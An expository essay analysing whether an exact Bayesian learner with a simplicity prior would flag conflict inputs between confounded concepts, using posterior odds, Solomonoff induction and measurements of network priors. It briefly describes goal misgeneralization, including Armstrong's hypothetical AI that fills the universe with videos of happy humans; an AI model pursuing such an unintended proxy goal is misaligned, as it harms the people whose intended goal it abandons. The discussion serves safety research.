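# Whether exact Bayesian inference with a simplicity-favoring prior would flag an ambiguous concept

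## Concepts the training data cannot tell apart, and what a warning would look like

In Bayesian inference, a learner starts with a weight on every hypothesis it can represent, adjusts the weights according to how well each hypothesis accounts for the data, and predicts by taking a weighted average over the hypotheses. In machine learning, the starting weights often favor simple hypotheses. This preference becomes a problem when two hypotheses fit the training data equally well and differ only on cases the data didn't cover. An ideal learner might keep substantial weight on both hypotheses and signal doubt when such a case comes up. Or the preference for simplicity might put so much weight on the simpler hypothesis that the learner has almost no doubt.

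The running example is a classifier, a program that assigns labels to images, whose training set holds only red circles, labelled 1, and blue squares, labelled 0. The concepts "red things are 1" and "circles are 1" both fit these labels exactly. They are confounded concepts, meaning that they give the same label to every training example but differ on some other inputs. A conflict input is one that they label differently, such as a red square, which is 1 by colour and 0 by shape. Both concepts would still fit perfectly if the training set gained ten thousand more red circles and blue squares.

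In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested this with training sets of simple drawn shapes. Colour, shape, scale and orientation always varied together, so any one of them predicted the label. They trained three kinds of network, ten times each from different random starting points, and then tested them on images that mixed the cues. All three kinds relied mainly on colour. When the correct answer was defined by any other cue, two of them scored 33.3%, which is chance for three classes, while the third had also learned a little about the other cues. On photographs of faces, no cue dominated as strongly, but the networks favoured ethnicity over gender and age.

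Colour isn't inherently the wrong answer, but people often mean something else. Vision scientists use conflict images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, to find out which cue an observer relies on. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) recounts that human observers classified such images almost exclusively by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet photographs showed a texture bias of 57.1% to 82.8%, depending on the architecture.

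Treating the ambiguity as a choice between two concepts is a simplification. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. Most chose the gem, apparently because of its colour. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it to the gem. Screens make yellow by combining red and green, so the most likely explanation is that some agents had learned to detect the goal through the red channel and others through the green. What a person calls "colour" was at least two concepts, and which one an agent learned depended on the random seed of its training run, which set the initial weights and the maze levels.

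### Where the question comes from

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who moved from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to the company Aligned AI, raised a more alarming form of the problem. He studies concept extrapolation, which a primer he co-wrote, *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), defines as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context to a more general one. This is necessary when features that used to occur together no longer do. For example, doctors could once define death as the heart stopping, until surgery produced patients whose hearts had stopped but who were out of bed the next day.

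In Armstrong's example, someone trains an AI on videos of happy humans to show it what to bring about. The videos fit the goal "make humans happy", but they also fit "make videos of happy humans", and a powerful system with that second goal would fill the universe with videos. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview from September 2022, he granted that the video goal is the best explanation of the training data, because it fits perfectly. He placed the intended goal below it in "probability, or simplicity, or fit", yet far above goals about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He called this a strong belief that he had not proved. He hopes that a system could generate both candidates, and then either get human feedback on them or pursue a cautious mixture.

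The size of that gap matters a good deal. If the intended goal trails by a factor of ten, a Bayesian learner still gives it a probability of about 9%, which is enough to prompt a question. If it trails by a factor of a billion, the intended goal is still formally a candidate but has no practical effect on what the system does.

Armstrong's toy example is closer to the red square. The training images show smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". In some later images, the face and the word don't match. He also warned that people undercount the candidate features. In a picture of one handwritten zero above another, a person picks out two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of either digit would also support the classification.

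### Ambiguity and novelty

A red square is a new combination of a familiar color and a familiar shape, unlike the inputs that most warning systems are designed to detect.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys classifiers that may decline to answer and distinguishes two grounds for declining. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot recover the correct relationship between features and label, either because classes overlap or because the model cannot represent the true function. Novelty rejection applies when the input is too unlike anything in the training set. The red square is ambiguous because no training example distinguishes the two concepts. Neither of the survey's causes of ambiguity applies, since the training labels were clean and the network can represent both concepts.

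Novelty does not describe it well either. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes novelty as occurring in regions with little or no training data. The red square is novel in this sense, but so is a red circle in a corner of the image where no circle had appeared before, and the two concepts agree on that circle.

Existing detectors may therefore miss inputs such as a red square, to which two concepts that fit the training data give different labels. According to *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), methods for recognizing objects of unknown classes work by detecting the absence of familiar features, but red and square are both familiar. COSTARR adds a check for unfamiliar features, and a red square has none. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the whole family of detectors on related grounds,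 arguing that some conflate high uncertainty with being outside the training distribution and others do the same with distance in feature space. Even if a detector flags a red square, this indicates that the image is unusual, not that the two concepts label it differently.

Ordinary neural classifiers model the probability of a label given an image, without modeling how common the image is. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such classifiers are therefore suited to ambiguity rejection but cannot do novelty rejection. So any warning about the red square from a Bayesian version of such a classifier has to appear in the label probabilities.

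### The Bayesian vocabulary

A neural network has parameters, often millions of numbers, which training adjusts. The parameter-function map takes each setting of these parameters to the function from images to labels that the network then computes. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) uses this map to define a prior over functions, P(f), which is the probability that an untrained network with randomly drawn parameters computes the function f. In the running example, the prior probabilities of the colour and shape functions are the shares of random networks that sort images by colour and by shape.

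The likelihood is the probability of the data under a hypothesis. With noise-free labels, it is 1 for a function that reproduces every training label and 0 for any other. "Red things are 1" and "circles are 1" both have a likelihood of 1, while "squares are 1" has a likelihood of 0 and is ruled out.

The posterior is the learner's belief after seeing the training set S:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S)

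P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. So the posterior keeps every function that fits, in the same proportions as in the prior.

To predict, the learner forms a Bayesian model average. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, writes it, for an image x, a label y, data D and parameters w, as

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Exact Bayesian inference averages the predictions of every parameter setting, weighted by posterior probability. If each setting gives a definite label, the averaged probability of label 0 at the red square is the total posterior weight of the settings that output 0 there. Wilson calls the uncertainty in this average epistemic, meaning uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct given limited data, and separates it from uncertainty due to noisy measurement.

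Ordinary training takes less computation than exact Bayesian inference because it searches for a single good parameter setting. With weight decay (a penalty on large parameter values), it approximates the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, the setting with the highest posterior density. The procedure uses a prior and a posterior, but Wilson denies that it is Bayesian at all, because it relies on a single hypothesis.

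Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. For two labels with probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. An even split at the red square gives 1 bit, and certainty gives 0.

One way to define simplicity is by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function in some chosen language. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so researchers use proxies. Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network of one family that could learn each cue with under 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even networks with 273,000 parameters failed to learn orientation to that standard. These results rank the cues by simplicity but don't measure the penalty in bits that a prior would give each one, so the difference of 16,400 parameters between shape and colour should not be read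 as 16,400 bits.

A simplicity prior gives simpler hypotheses higher probability. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) summarizes, a program's probability decays exponentially with its length. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that if two theories have equal likelihood, the one with the shorter description ends up exponentially more probable. This matters for confounded concepts because they fit the training data equally well.

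Neural network priors also favor simple functions, and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) attributes networks' reliance on easy cues to this preference. However, *Solomonoff induction* (2026) questions whether it is useful, "or even meaningful", to treat a network's prior as a proxy for Solomonoff's universal prior. A preference for simplicity also does not guarantee good generalization. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) observes that the classical proofs tie good generalization to the simplicity of whole classes of models, and it finds a gap in newer accounts that appeal to simpler models among those that fit the training data perfectly.

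### What counts as a flag

A learner flags an ambiguity if, at a conflict input, it gives the less favored concept's answer a probability above a stated threshold. The threshold is necessary because an exact posterior never rules out a function that fits the data and had some prior probability. The shape answer at the red square therefore always has a probability above zero, and without a threshold even one chance in a billion billion would count as a flag.

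| Probability of the shape answer | Entropy (bits) | Flag at a 5% threshold | Flag at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| 10% | 0.47 | yes | yes |
| 3% | 0.19 | no | yes |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | no | no |

Two people could agree about the learner and still disagree about whether it gave a warning in the third row. The same choice of threshold appears in work on the reject option. *Classification with Reject Option* describes a rule for declining to answer when the highest label probability is below a threshold t. With two labels, this is the same as flagging when the less likely label's probability exceeds 1 − t. A higher t leaves fewer errors among the answers given but leads to more refusals.

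The threshold can be set by comparing harms. If a wrong label does as much harm as a hundred unnecessary questions to a human supervisor, asking is worthwhile once the rival answer's probability passes 1%. But the threshold also has to be higher than the rate of label noise. If 2% of the training labels are wrong, a well-calibrated learner will give label 0 a probability of about 2% on an ordinary red circle, so a 1% threshold would flag nearly every image.

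### Two explanations of a confident answer

Suppose a trained network labels the red square 1 with probability 99.9%. Two explanations for that confidence lead to opposite expectations about an exact Bayesian learner.

Wilson attributes the problem to training. The data seldom determine a network's parameters, and many different settings are "compelling explanations" of the same data. Large valleys of parameter settings have very low loss, and the functions along them make meaningfully different predictions on test data. Ordinary training keeps only one setting, so its predictions are overconfident. A learner that averaged over the whole posterior would include the other settings, some of which would presumably sort by shape. The maze agents lend this some support, since retraining with only the seed changed could change which object an agent pursued.

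The rival account attributes the network's confidence to the prior. Mingard and colleagues estimated how often training arrives at each function that fits the data, and found that these frequencies closely matched an approximation to the Bayesian posterior. Among functions with no training error, posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training found the few functions that dominated the posterior. If that holds for confounded concepts, training discards very little that matters, and the full posterior would be about as confident as the single network because its prior already favoured colour.

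Neither body of evidence settles the case of the red square. The probabilities of individual functions can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, but this does not determine the model average at one image, where a great many improbable functions could add up to several per cent. Repeated training runs can also miss uncommon solutions. The ten runs per network in the colour experiment gave consistent results, but if 5% of runs produced shape solutions, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing none in ten runs.

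The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Wilson concedes that a sharply peaked posterior would leave almost no difference between averaging and ordinary training. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, add a second condition, that predictions should not vary much across the region where the posterior has its mass. For confounded concepts, this second condition probably determines whether averaging matters. A posterior can spread over an enormous range of parameter settings, but if nearly all of them compute the colour function, averaging them would hardly change the answer at the red square. Inspecting the trained network cannot show whether nearly all of them do, since both accounts predict the same 99.9%.

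## Computing the posterior odds between two confounded concepts

An exact Bayesian learner's confidence at the red square depends on how strongly its prior favors colour over shape. To see why, write Bayes' rule once for the colour function and once for the shape function, then divide. P(S) appears in both and drops out:

P(colour | S) / P(shape | S) = [P(S | colour) / P(S | shape)] × [P(colour) / P(shape)]

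Both likelihoods are 1, so the first bracket equals 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Label noise doesn't change this. If each label has a 2% chance of being wrong, both likelihoods fall below 1 by the same amount, because the two functions predict the same label for every training image.

A simplicity prior charges for complexity in bits. If shape costs Δ bits more than colour (the complexity gap), the prior odds are 2^Δ to 1. Suppose for now that no other function fits the data. The posterior probability of shape, and so of label 0 at the red square, is then

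p = 1 / (1 + 2^Δ)

| Complexity gap Δ (bits) | Odds in favor of colour | Probability of the shape answer | Entropy at the red square (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 20 | about a million to 1 | 0.000001 | 0.00002 |

The probability of the shape answer exceeds a threshold t when Δ is less than log₂((1 − t)/t). This limit is about 4.2 bits for a 5% threshold, 6.6 bits for 1%, and just under 10 bits for 0.1%, so each tenfold cut in the threshold raises the limit by only a little over 3 bits. These are small differences in complexity, since one extra character in a computer program, at the usual eight bits, puts the odds at 256 to 1.

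*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes an AI that would average over theories instead of committing to one. If two explanations of the data are equally good and only one predicts that an action is harmful, an ordinary network may arbitrarily settle on the harmless explanation, while an averaging system would report a substantial probability of harm. This argument holds if "equally good" means equally probable after seeing the data. If it means only that the explanations fit the data equally well, the paper's simplicity prior can make the reported probability of harm negligible. An explanation that predicts harm but takes 20 more bits to state adds about one in a million to the estimated risk. The paper restricts its proposal to interpretations that are "sufficiently plausible", but a 5% threshold would exclude an interpretation five or more bits longer than its rival.

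### A concept is usually many functions

So far "shape" has meant a single function. In practice, many functions separate circles from squares and disagree about ovals, rounded squares or half-hidden circles. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses the term partial hypothesis for a set of this kind. "The coin lands heads between 50% and 75% of the time" is partial, because it covers every exact bias in that range, while "70% of the time" is complete. The prior probability of a set is the sum over its members:

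P(shape concept) = Σ P(f), over all functions f that sort by shape

The learner's answer at the red square depends on these sums. Suppose every shape function takes 10 more bits to describe than every colour function, but there are 64 times as many shape functions. Each shape function has 1/1,024 of the weight of a colour function, so the shape functions together have 1/16 of the colour functions' total weight. Since 64 is 2⁶, the effective gap is 10 − 6 = 4 bits. Shape's share of the total weight is 1/17, or about 6%, which a 5% threshold would flag. Comparing one colour function with one shape function would give shape a share of only 0.1%, which is below the threshold.

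If there were 1,024 times as many shape functions, the two concepts would be equally probable, and with more than that, shape would be more probable. Yet the most probable single function would still sort by colour. A learner that kept only that function would answer "1" at the red square and give no sign of ambiguity, even if shape functions held most of the posterior probability.

Josh Tenenbaum's number game has a prior of this kind. A player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept and has to judge which other numbers belong. *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006) describes a version with 40 arithmetical concepts, such as "even numbers", and 5,050 intervals, such as "12 to 31". The arithmetical concepts share two thirds of the prior equally, a fraction Tenenbaum chose by hand, and the intervals share the remaining third. One arithmetical concept is therefore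 about 250 times as probable as one interval, a gap of about 8 bits. As a class, the arithmetical concepts are twice as probable as the intervals, a gap of 1 bit.

Only functions that fit the training data remain in the sum, so the odds between classes this broad can change if one class loses a larger share of its members than the other. Of the 5,050 intervals, 1,360 contain the number 16, and only 74 contain 2, 8, 16 and 64. The likelihoods still cancel between any two functions that fit, but it is safer to count the variants that fit the training data than all the variants one can think of.

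### Grue and the choice of language

A well-known philosophical example of confounded concepts is Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

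The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, applied Bayes' rule to the two generalizations. Both imply that the emeralds examined so far would be green, so the observations multiply the probability of each by the same factor, 1/P(E), where E is the evidence. On Sober's analysis, green emeralds therefore confirm both generalizations, whereas Goodman held that they confirm only the first. If confirmation is measured as posterior minus prior, the green hypothesis gains more, but only because its prior was higher. Similarly, every red circle in the training set raises the probability of both the shape concept and the colour concept.

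Sober questioned where such a prior could come from. He saw no way to give the two hypotheses objective probabilities unless a chance process had produced the colours of emeralds, and he thought a subjective prior was merely somebody's opinion. He suggested that people find the green hypothesis more plausible because they hold other theories about the world, such as that emeralds share a physical structure that determines their colour.

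Drawing a neural network's parameters at random is a chance process of the kind Sober asked for, because it gives each function a definite probability. But these probabilities describe the network, and they don't make colour more likely to be what the person who labelled the images had in mind.

Dropping the preference for simplicity doesn't help. Suppose every possible way of labelling the images has the same prior probability. Among the labellings that fit the training set, half give the red square a 0, so the learner flags it. Half also give a 0 to any red circle that was not in the training set, so the learner flags that too. Sober described a similar case, in which someone fills an urn with a thousand balls from a source that is half red and half green. Drawing 250 green balls makes it more likely that the whole urn is green, but the next ball still has a 50% chance of being green. (Sober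 has each ball go back into the urn, which would make green more likely on the next draw. The example works if the balls stay out.)

A learner therefore needs some preference among hypotheses, and a preference for short descriptions depends on the language used. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists this among the problems a theory of induction must overcome. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", the hypothesis that emeralds will turn blue is shorter. Translating between the languages reverses the sign of Δ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) describes the underlying problem as how to distinguish predicates that people can extend from past cases to new ones, called projectible predicates, from those they can't.

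In a blog post on the puzzle, *Green emeralds grue diamonds*, Armstrong imagined a planet where several green suns are always visible and a blue sun rises and sets. Diamonds there look blue when the blue sun is up and green when it isn't, so the inhabitants have an everyday word for grue. He concluded that categories are natural only relative to the universe one lives in. On Earth, people need to know the time to tell whether an object is grue, but not to tell whether it is green.

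For a network, the form of the input is part of the description language. An image usually arrives as red, green and blue values for each pixel, so an object's colour is almost given, while its shape has to be computed from many pixels. If the same images arrived as outlines with a faint trace of colour, shape would probably be simpler to describe.

### Solomonoff's prior

*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) proposed using a universal Turing machine as the language. This is an idealized computer that can imitate any other computer, given the right instructions. If its input comes from fair coin flips, the chance that the first k flips spell out a particular k-bit program is 2^−k, which is why the penalty on length is exponential. The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that such random input makes the machine print it. *Solomonoff induction* explains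 that this chance is a sum over all the minimal inputs that produce the sequence, so here too a hypothesis with many variants can make up for their individual length.

Δ depends on the choice of universal machine. The usual reply is the invariance theorem. Any two universal machines can simulate each other, so the complexities they assign differ by at most a constant, the length of the simulating program. This constant becomes negligible when averaged over a long enough sequence.

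But a few bits can decide whether a concept is flagged. If each machine needs a 50-bit program to imitate the other, the theorem allows Δ to differ by up to 100 bits between them, while a 5% threshold flags the concept only if Δ is within 4.2 bits of zero. *Solomonoff induction* adds that if one fixes the sequence before choosing the two machines, the ratio of the probabilities they assign to it "can be literally anything".

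Solomonoff's theory also bounds prediction error. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* states that, for a sequence with no randomness, the probabilities the learner gives to wrong symbols over all time sum to at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The bound covers only inputs that arrive, so a learner that never sees a red square satisfies it whatever label it would have predicted for one. If red squares do appear, with noise-free labels that follow shape, a learner with a 20-bit gap makes one very confident mistake and then rules out colour permanently.

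### Parameters that the data cannot identify

Statisticians face the same problem when a model has more parameters than the data can pin down. Suppose the data depend only on the sum of two numbers, a + b. A million observations may show that the sum is 10, but they can't show whether a is 3 or 7. Once the sum is known, beliefs about a are exactly what the prior said they should be:

p(a | a + b, data) = p(a | a + b)

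The conditional posterior equals the conditional prior. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, observed that a Bayesian can always analyze a nonidentified model if the prior is a proper probability distribution, but that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* cites Poirier for the consequence that the prior's influence persists in large samples, whereas it disappears for parameters that the data can identify.

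In the running example, the training data determine how the function labels red circles and blue squares, but not how it labels cases where colour and shape conflict, such as a red square. The learner can still become more confident about the red square during training, without any evidence that distinguishes the two concepts. Suppose the learner considers four functions, "red things are 1", "red things are 0", "circles are 1" and "circles are 0", with prior weights in the ratio 8 : 8 : 1 : 1. Before training, the functions that label the red square 0 are "red things are 0" and "circles are 1". They have 9 of the 18 units of weight, so the probability of a 0 is 50%. Training eliminates "red things are 0" and "circles are 0", which lowers the probability of a 0 to 1/9, or 11%, while the odds between colour and shape stay at 8 to 1.

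Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, derived a large-sample approximation to the posterior in models of this kind and used it to compare Bayesian credible sets with frequentist confidence sets. The two kinds of set differ for the red square. A 95% credible set contains at least 95% of the posterior probability. With a gap of 5 bits, the answer "1" alone has 97%, so the smallest such set leaves out the shape answer. A 95% confidence set must contain the right answer at least 95% of the time, whichever concept is true. Because both concepts produce the same training data, a method can meet this standard only by including both answers for at least 90% of possible training sets. The frequentist method would in effect give a warning, but it would rarely choose between the concepts.

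In econometrics, *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (2021) calls the part of a prior that no data can correct the "unrevisable prior" and offers ways to measure how much a conclusion depends on it. Conclusions about confounded concepts depend heavily on it. If someone estimates the gap at 6 bits but could be wrong by 3 in either direction, the probability of the shape answer could be anywhere from 0.2% to 11%.

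### When the examples come from the concept itself

The likelihoods cancel because the learner takes the training images as given and scores each function only by how well it predicts their labels. If the concept also influenced which images appeared in the training set, the data could favor one confounded concept over the other.

In the number game, a player who learns that 16, 8, 2 and 64 belong to a concept will probably guess "powers of two", although "even numbers" also fits. Murphy explains this with the strong sampling assumption, that the examples are random draws from the concept. If the concept were "even numbers", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all four were powers of two. Under this assumption, n examples have likelihood (1/size)ⁿ, where size is the number of members in the concept. The range contains 6 powers of two and 50 even numbers, so the likelihood ratio for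 the four examples is (50/6)⁴ in favor of powers of two, which is almost 5,000 to 1, or about 12 bits.

"Powers of two except 32" has only five members, so its likelihood is about twice that of "powers of two". The posterior favors "powers of two" only if the prior penalizes the version with the exception by more than about one bit.

Under weak sampling, by contrast, someone picks numbers without regard to the concept and then labels them. Every concept that fits the data has the same likelihood, so the tie remains. Murphy considers a learner that assumes weak sampling and gives equal weight to three concepts: powers of two, even numbers, and all numbers in the range. The learner gives 88 a 2/3 probability of belonging to the concept and 87 a 1/3 probability, and seeing more powers of two would never change these figures. Murphy counts this as a defect because the learner never settles on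 the true concept, but the lasting uncertainty might be useful to someone who wants a warning about 88.

*Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, by Navarro, Dry and Lee, proposes a model between strong and weak sampling, in which each example is strongly sampled with probability θ and otherwise gives no information about the concept's size. Someone learning about the strength of beer, for instance, shouldn't treat a second bottle of the same brand as new evidence. In two experiments, most people generalized as if they assumed some mixture of strong and weak sampling, though the mixture varied widely between individuals. Even with θ at 0.1, the four numbers above favor powers of two over even numbers by about 30 to 1.

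Strong sampling has a less obvious effect on the red square. Suppose the world contains equal numbers of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares, and that someone draws the examples of each label at random from the things that deserve it. Four concepts fit a training set of red circles labelled 1 and blue squares labelled 0:

| Concept | Label of the red square | Chance that an example of 1 is a red circle | Chance that an example of 0 is a blue square | Product |
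|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red things are 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Circles are 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Only red circles are 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Everything except blue squares is 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The odds between colour and shape stay the same because the two concepts are the same size. But the odds of each against either of the last two concepts fall by a factor of 4/3 with every pair of examples, so 25 pairs are enough to overcome a 10-bit prior penalty on the last two. Those two disagree about the red square. If they have equal prior probability, the learner ends up close to 50% on whether the red square fits the concept, and flags it. This happens because the learner treats the absence of red squares and blue circles from the training set as evidence.

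An ordinary image classifier can't make this inference, because it doesn't model how common each kind of image is. Its posterior odds between colour and shape therefore equal its prior odds.

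## Measuring how strongly a network's prior favors the simpler concept

The training data don't change the odds between colour and shape, so whether an exact Bayesian classifier would flag the red square depends on how strongly the untrained network favours one over the other. In principle, we can measure this by drawing the network's parameters at random many times and counting how often it computes each function. If about 1,000 random networks compute the colour function for every one that computes the shape function, the complexity gap Δ is about 10 bits.

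### Counting random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, carried out this count on a network small enough for the same function to come up more than once. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 such lists, or about 3 × 10^38. In a sample of ten billion random networks, some functions came up repeatedly, and their frequencies varied by as many orders of magnitude as the sample size could show. If every function were equally probable, the ten billion networks would almost certainly have computed ten billion different functions.

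The functions' probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, in which the function at rank r, counting from the most common, has a probability proportional to 1/r. On this curve the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less probable. Most of that range is extrapolated by assuming that the curve keeps its shape, because ten billion samples are only enough to estimate probabilities down to about 10^−10.

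The probable functions were also simple. The paper explains this with a bound from algorithmic information theory, which applies to many kinds of input-output map besides neural networks:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. Valle Pérez and colleagues approximated Kolmogorov complexity with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. They wrote out a function's 128 output bits in a fixed order and measured how much the list could shrink by storing repeated patterns only once.

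The formula limits how probable a complex function can be, but it sets no minimum for a simple one. If shape's K is 10 higher than colour's, the upper bound on its probability is 10a bits lower, but either function may be far below its own bound, so Δ could be larger than 10a, smaller, or even negative. The same theory implies that functions drawn at random from the prior usually lie close to the bound. This is of limited help here because a person chose "red" and "circle" for their meaning rather than drawing them from the prior.

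Using compressed length as a stand-in for complexity can also give the wrong gap between two confounded concepts. Suppose the seven-input network trains only on inputs whose first two bits agree, and the label equals both, so that "copy the first bit" and "copy the second bit" fit the training data equally well. Random initialization treats all the inputs alike, so the two functions have the same prior probability and the gap is zero. But if the 128 possible inputs are listed in numerical order, the first function's output is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, while the second function's output changes every 32 places and compresses slightly less well. A gap estimated from the compressed lengths could therefore be wrong by several bits, which is a large error because, with a 5% threshold, the gap can be at most 4.2 bits for the concept to be flagged.

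Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested a four-layer convolutional network, a standard type for images, on 1,000 photographs. Among the labelings that random parameters produced, the more probable ones were again simpler, this time measured by how densely the boundaries between labels lie around the images. This extends the general pattern to larger networks but doesn't give the odds between any two particular concepts.

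### The total weight at each level of complexity

The 2018 count had a weakness as an explanation of why networks generalize. Changing the distribution of the random parameters barely changed the result, so there was no way to reduce the bias and observe the effect. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this with a ten-layer network of tanh units, which follow an S-shaped curve. The earlier network used ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. If the random weights of such a tanh network have a large enough spread, it enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

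They drew 10^8 random networks and found that the preference for simple functions weakened as the spread, σ, rose from 1 to 8. They estimated that at σ = 8 the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, within a total range of about 38 orders of magnitude. Yet when they trained σ = 1 and σ = 8 networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64, the chaotic σ = 8 networks made far more errors on simple targets. Over 1,000 training runs, the σ = 8 network typically found functions more complex than the target, while the function the σ = 1 network found most often was typically simpler than the target.

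A factor of 10^25 was too small because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each one has a weight proportional to 2^−K, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total weight. The table shows this cancellation and what happens if each function's weight falls slightly more slowly.

| Complexity K | Number of functions | Weight of each (2^−K) | Total weight | Total weight if each has 2^−0.9K |
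|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | about 1/1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 50 | about 10^15 | about 10^−15 | 1 | 32 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | about 10^−30 | 1 | 1,024 |

At σ = 1, Mingard and colleagues found that the total was nearly flat across complexity levels, and the ReLU network's prior was similar. At σ = 8, most of the weight was on complex functions. In one comparison with 100 training inputs, they took 10,000 samples of each network. The σ = 1 samples included no solutions with a complexity above about 70, and the σ = 8 samples included none below it.

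Under a flat distribution, complex functions together have a non-negligible probability, even though each one alone has a negligible probability. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, interprets flatness as giving the network access to hypotheses with a large range of complexities. The combined probability of the complex functions matters at the red square, where the probability of label 0 comes partly from functions that sort by shape and partly from complicated functions that follow neither concept but happen to give this image a 0. These complicated functions would create similar doubt about a red circle that was not in the training set. To test whether a learner has detected the ambiguity, one should therefore compare its doubt about the red square with its doubt about a new red circle.

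Flatness alone doesn't narrow the gap between shape and colour. Suppose the simplest shape function takes 10 more bits than the simplest colour function. Both have more complicated variants, such as "circles are 1, except very small ones". If about 2^r exceptions take r extra bits each, and each exception divides a function's weight by 2^r, then the variants increase the total weight of both concepts by the same proportion, and the gap stays near 10 bits. It narrows only if shape has more variants than colour for the same number of extra bits, as in the earlier example with 64 times as many shape functions.

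Mingard and colleagues repeated parts of the study on MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, where a larger spread of weights again led to worse generalization. For images, they could estimate only a coarse prior over complexity levels, using 20,000 random networks, and the systems were too large to calculate the likelihoods directly. So the detailed probabilities come from the seven-input problem, and the evidence about colour and shape has to come from less direct experiments.

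### Cues that predict the label equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues' experiment with drawn shapes comes closest to the running example. They tested a fully connected network, a residual network and a vision transformer in a setup they call WCST-ML, after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. All three networks preferred colour, then scale when colour was no longer predictive. On faces, none of the three labelled cues (ethnicity, gender and age) could account for the networks' perfect accuracy on images where all the cues agreed, so the networks had presumably found at least one other, unlabelled cue.

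Measuring the prior odds requires comparing the total probability of the parameter settings that sort by colour with that of the settings that sort by shape. Scimeca and colleagues examined the geometry of the parameter space in several ways, but they did not measure those probabilities.

They first needed networks that had learned the less favored cues, which ordinary training on the ambiguous images seldom produces. So they trained on the full range of images, including those where the cues conflict, with labels that followed the chosen cue. The loss surface was relatively flat and wide around the colour solutions and narrower around the orientation solutions. They then moved each solution's parameters by a random amount, retrained the network on the ambiguous images for 50 epochs (passes through the data), and checked which cue it used. Colour networks returned to colour even after large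 moves. Networks that had started with any other cue increasingly ended up using colour as the moves got larger.

This second test measures the basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training arrives at a given kind of solution. A basin differs from posterior volume because it includes starting points that fit the training data badly, to which the posterior gives almost no weight. The experiment also measured distance, which is a very poor guide to volume in a space with many dimensions. With 10,000 parameters, a ball whose radius is 1% larger has about 10^43 times the volume. The order of the cues was not entirely consistent either, since shape had a wider basin than scale but the residual network relied more on scale.

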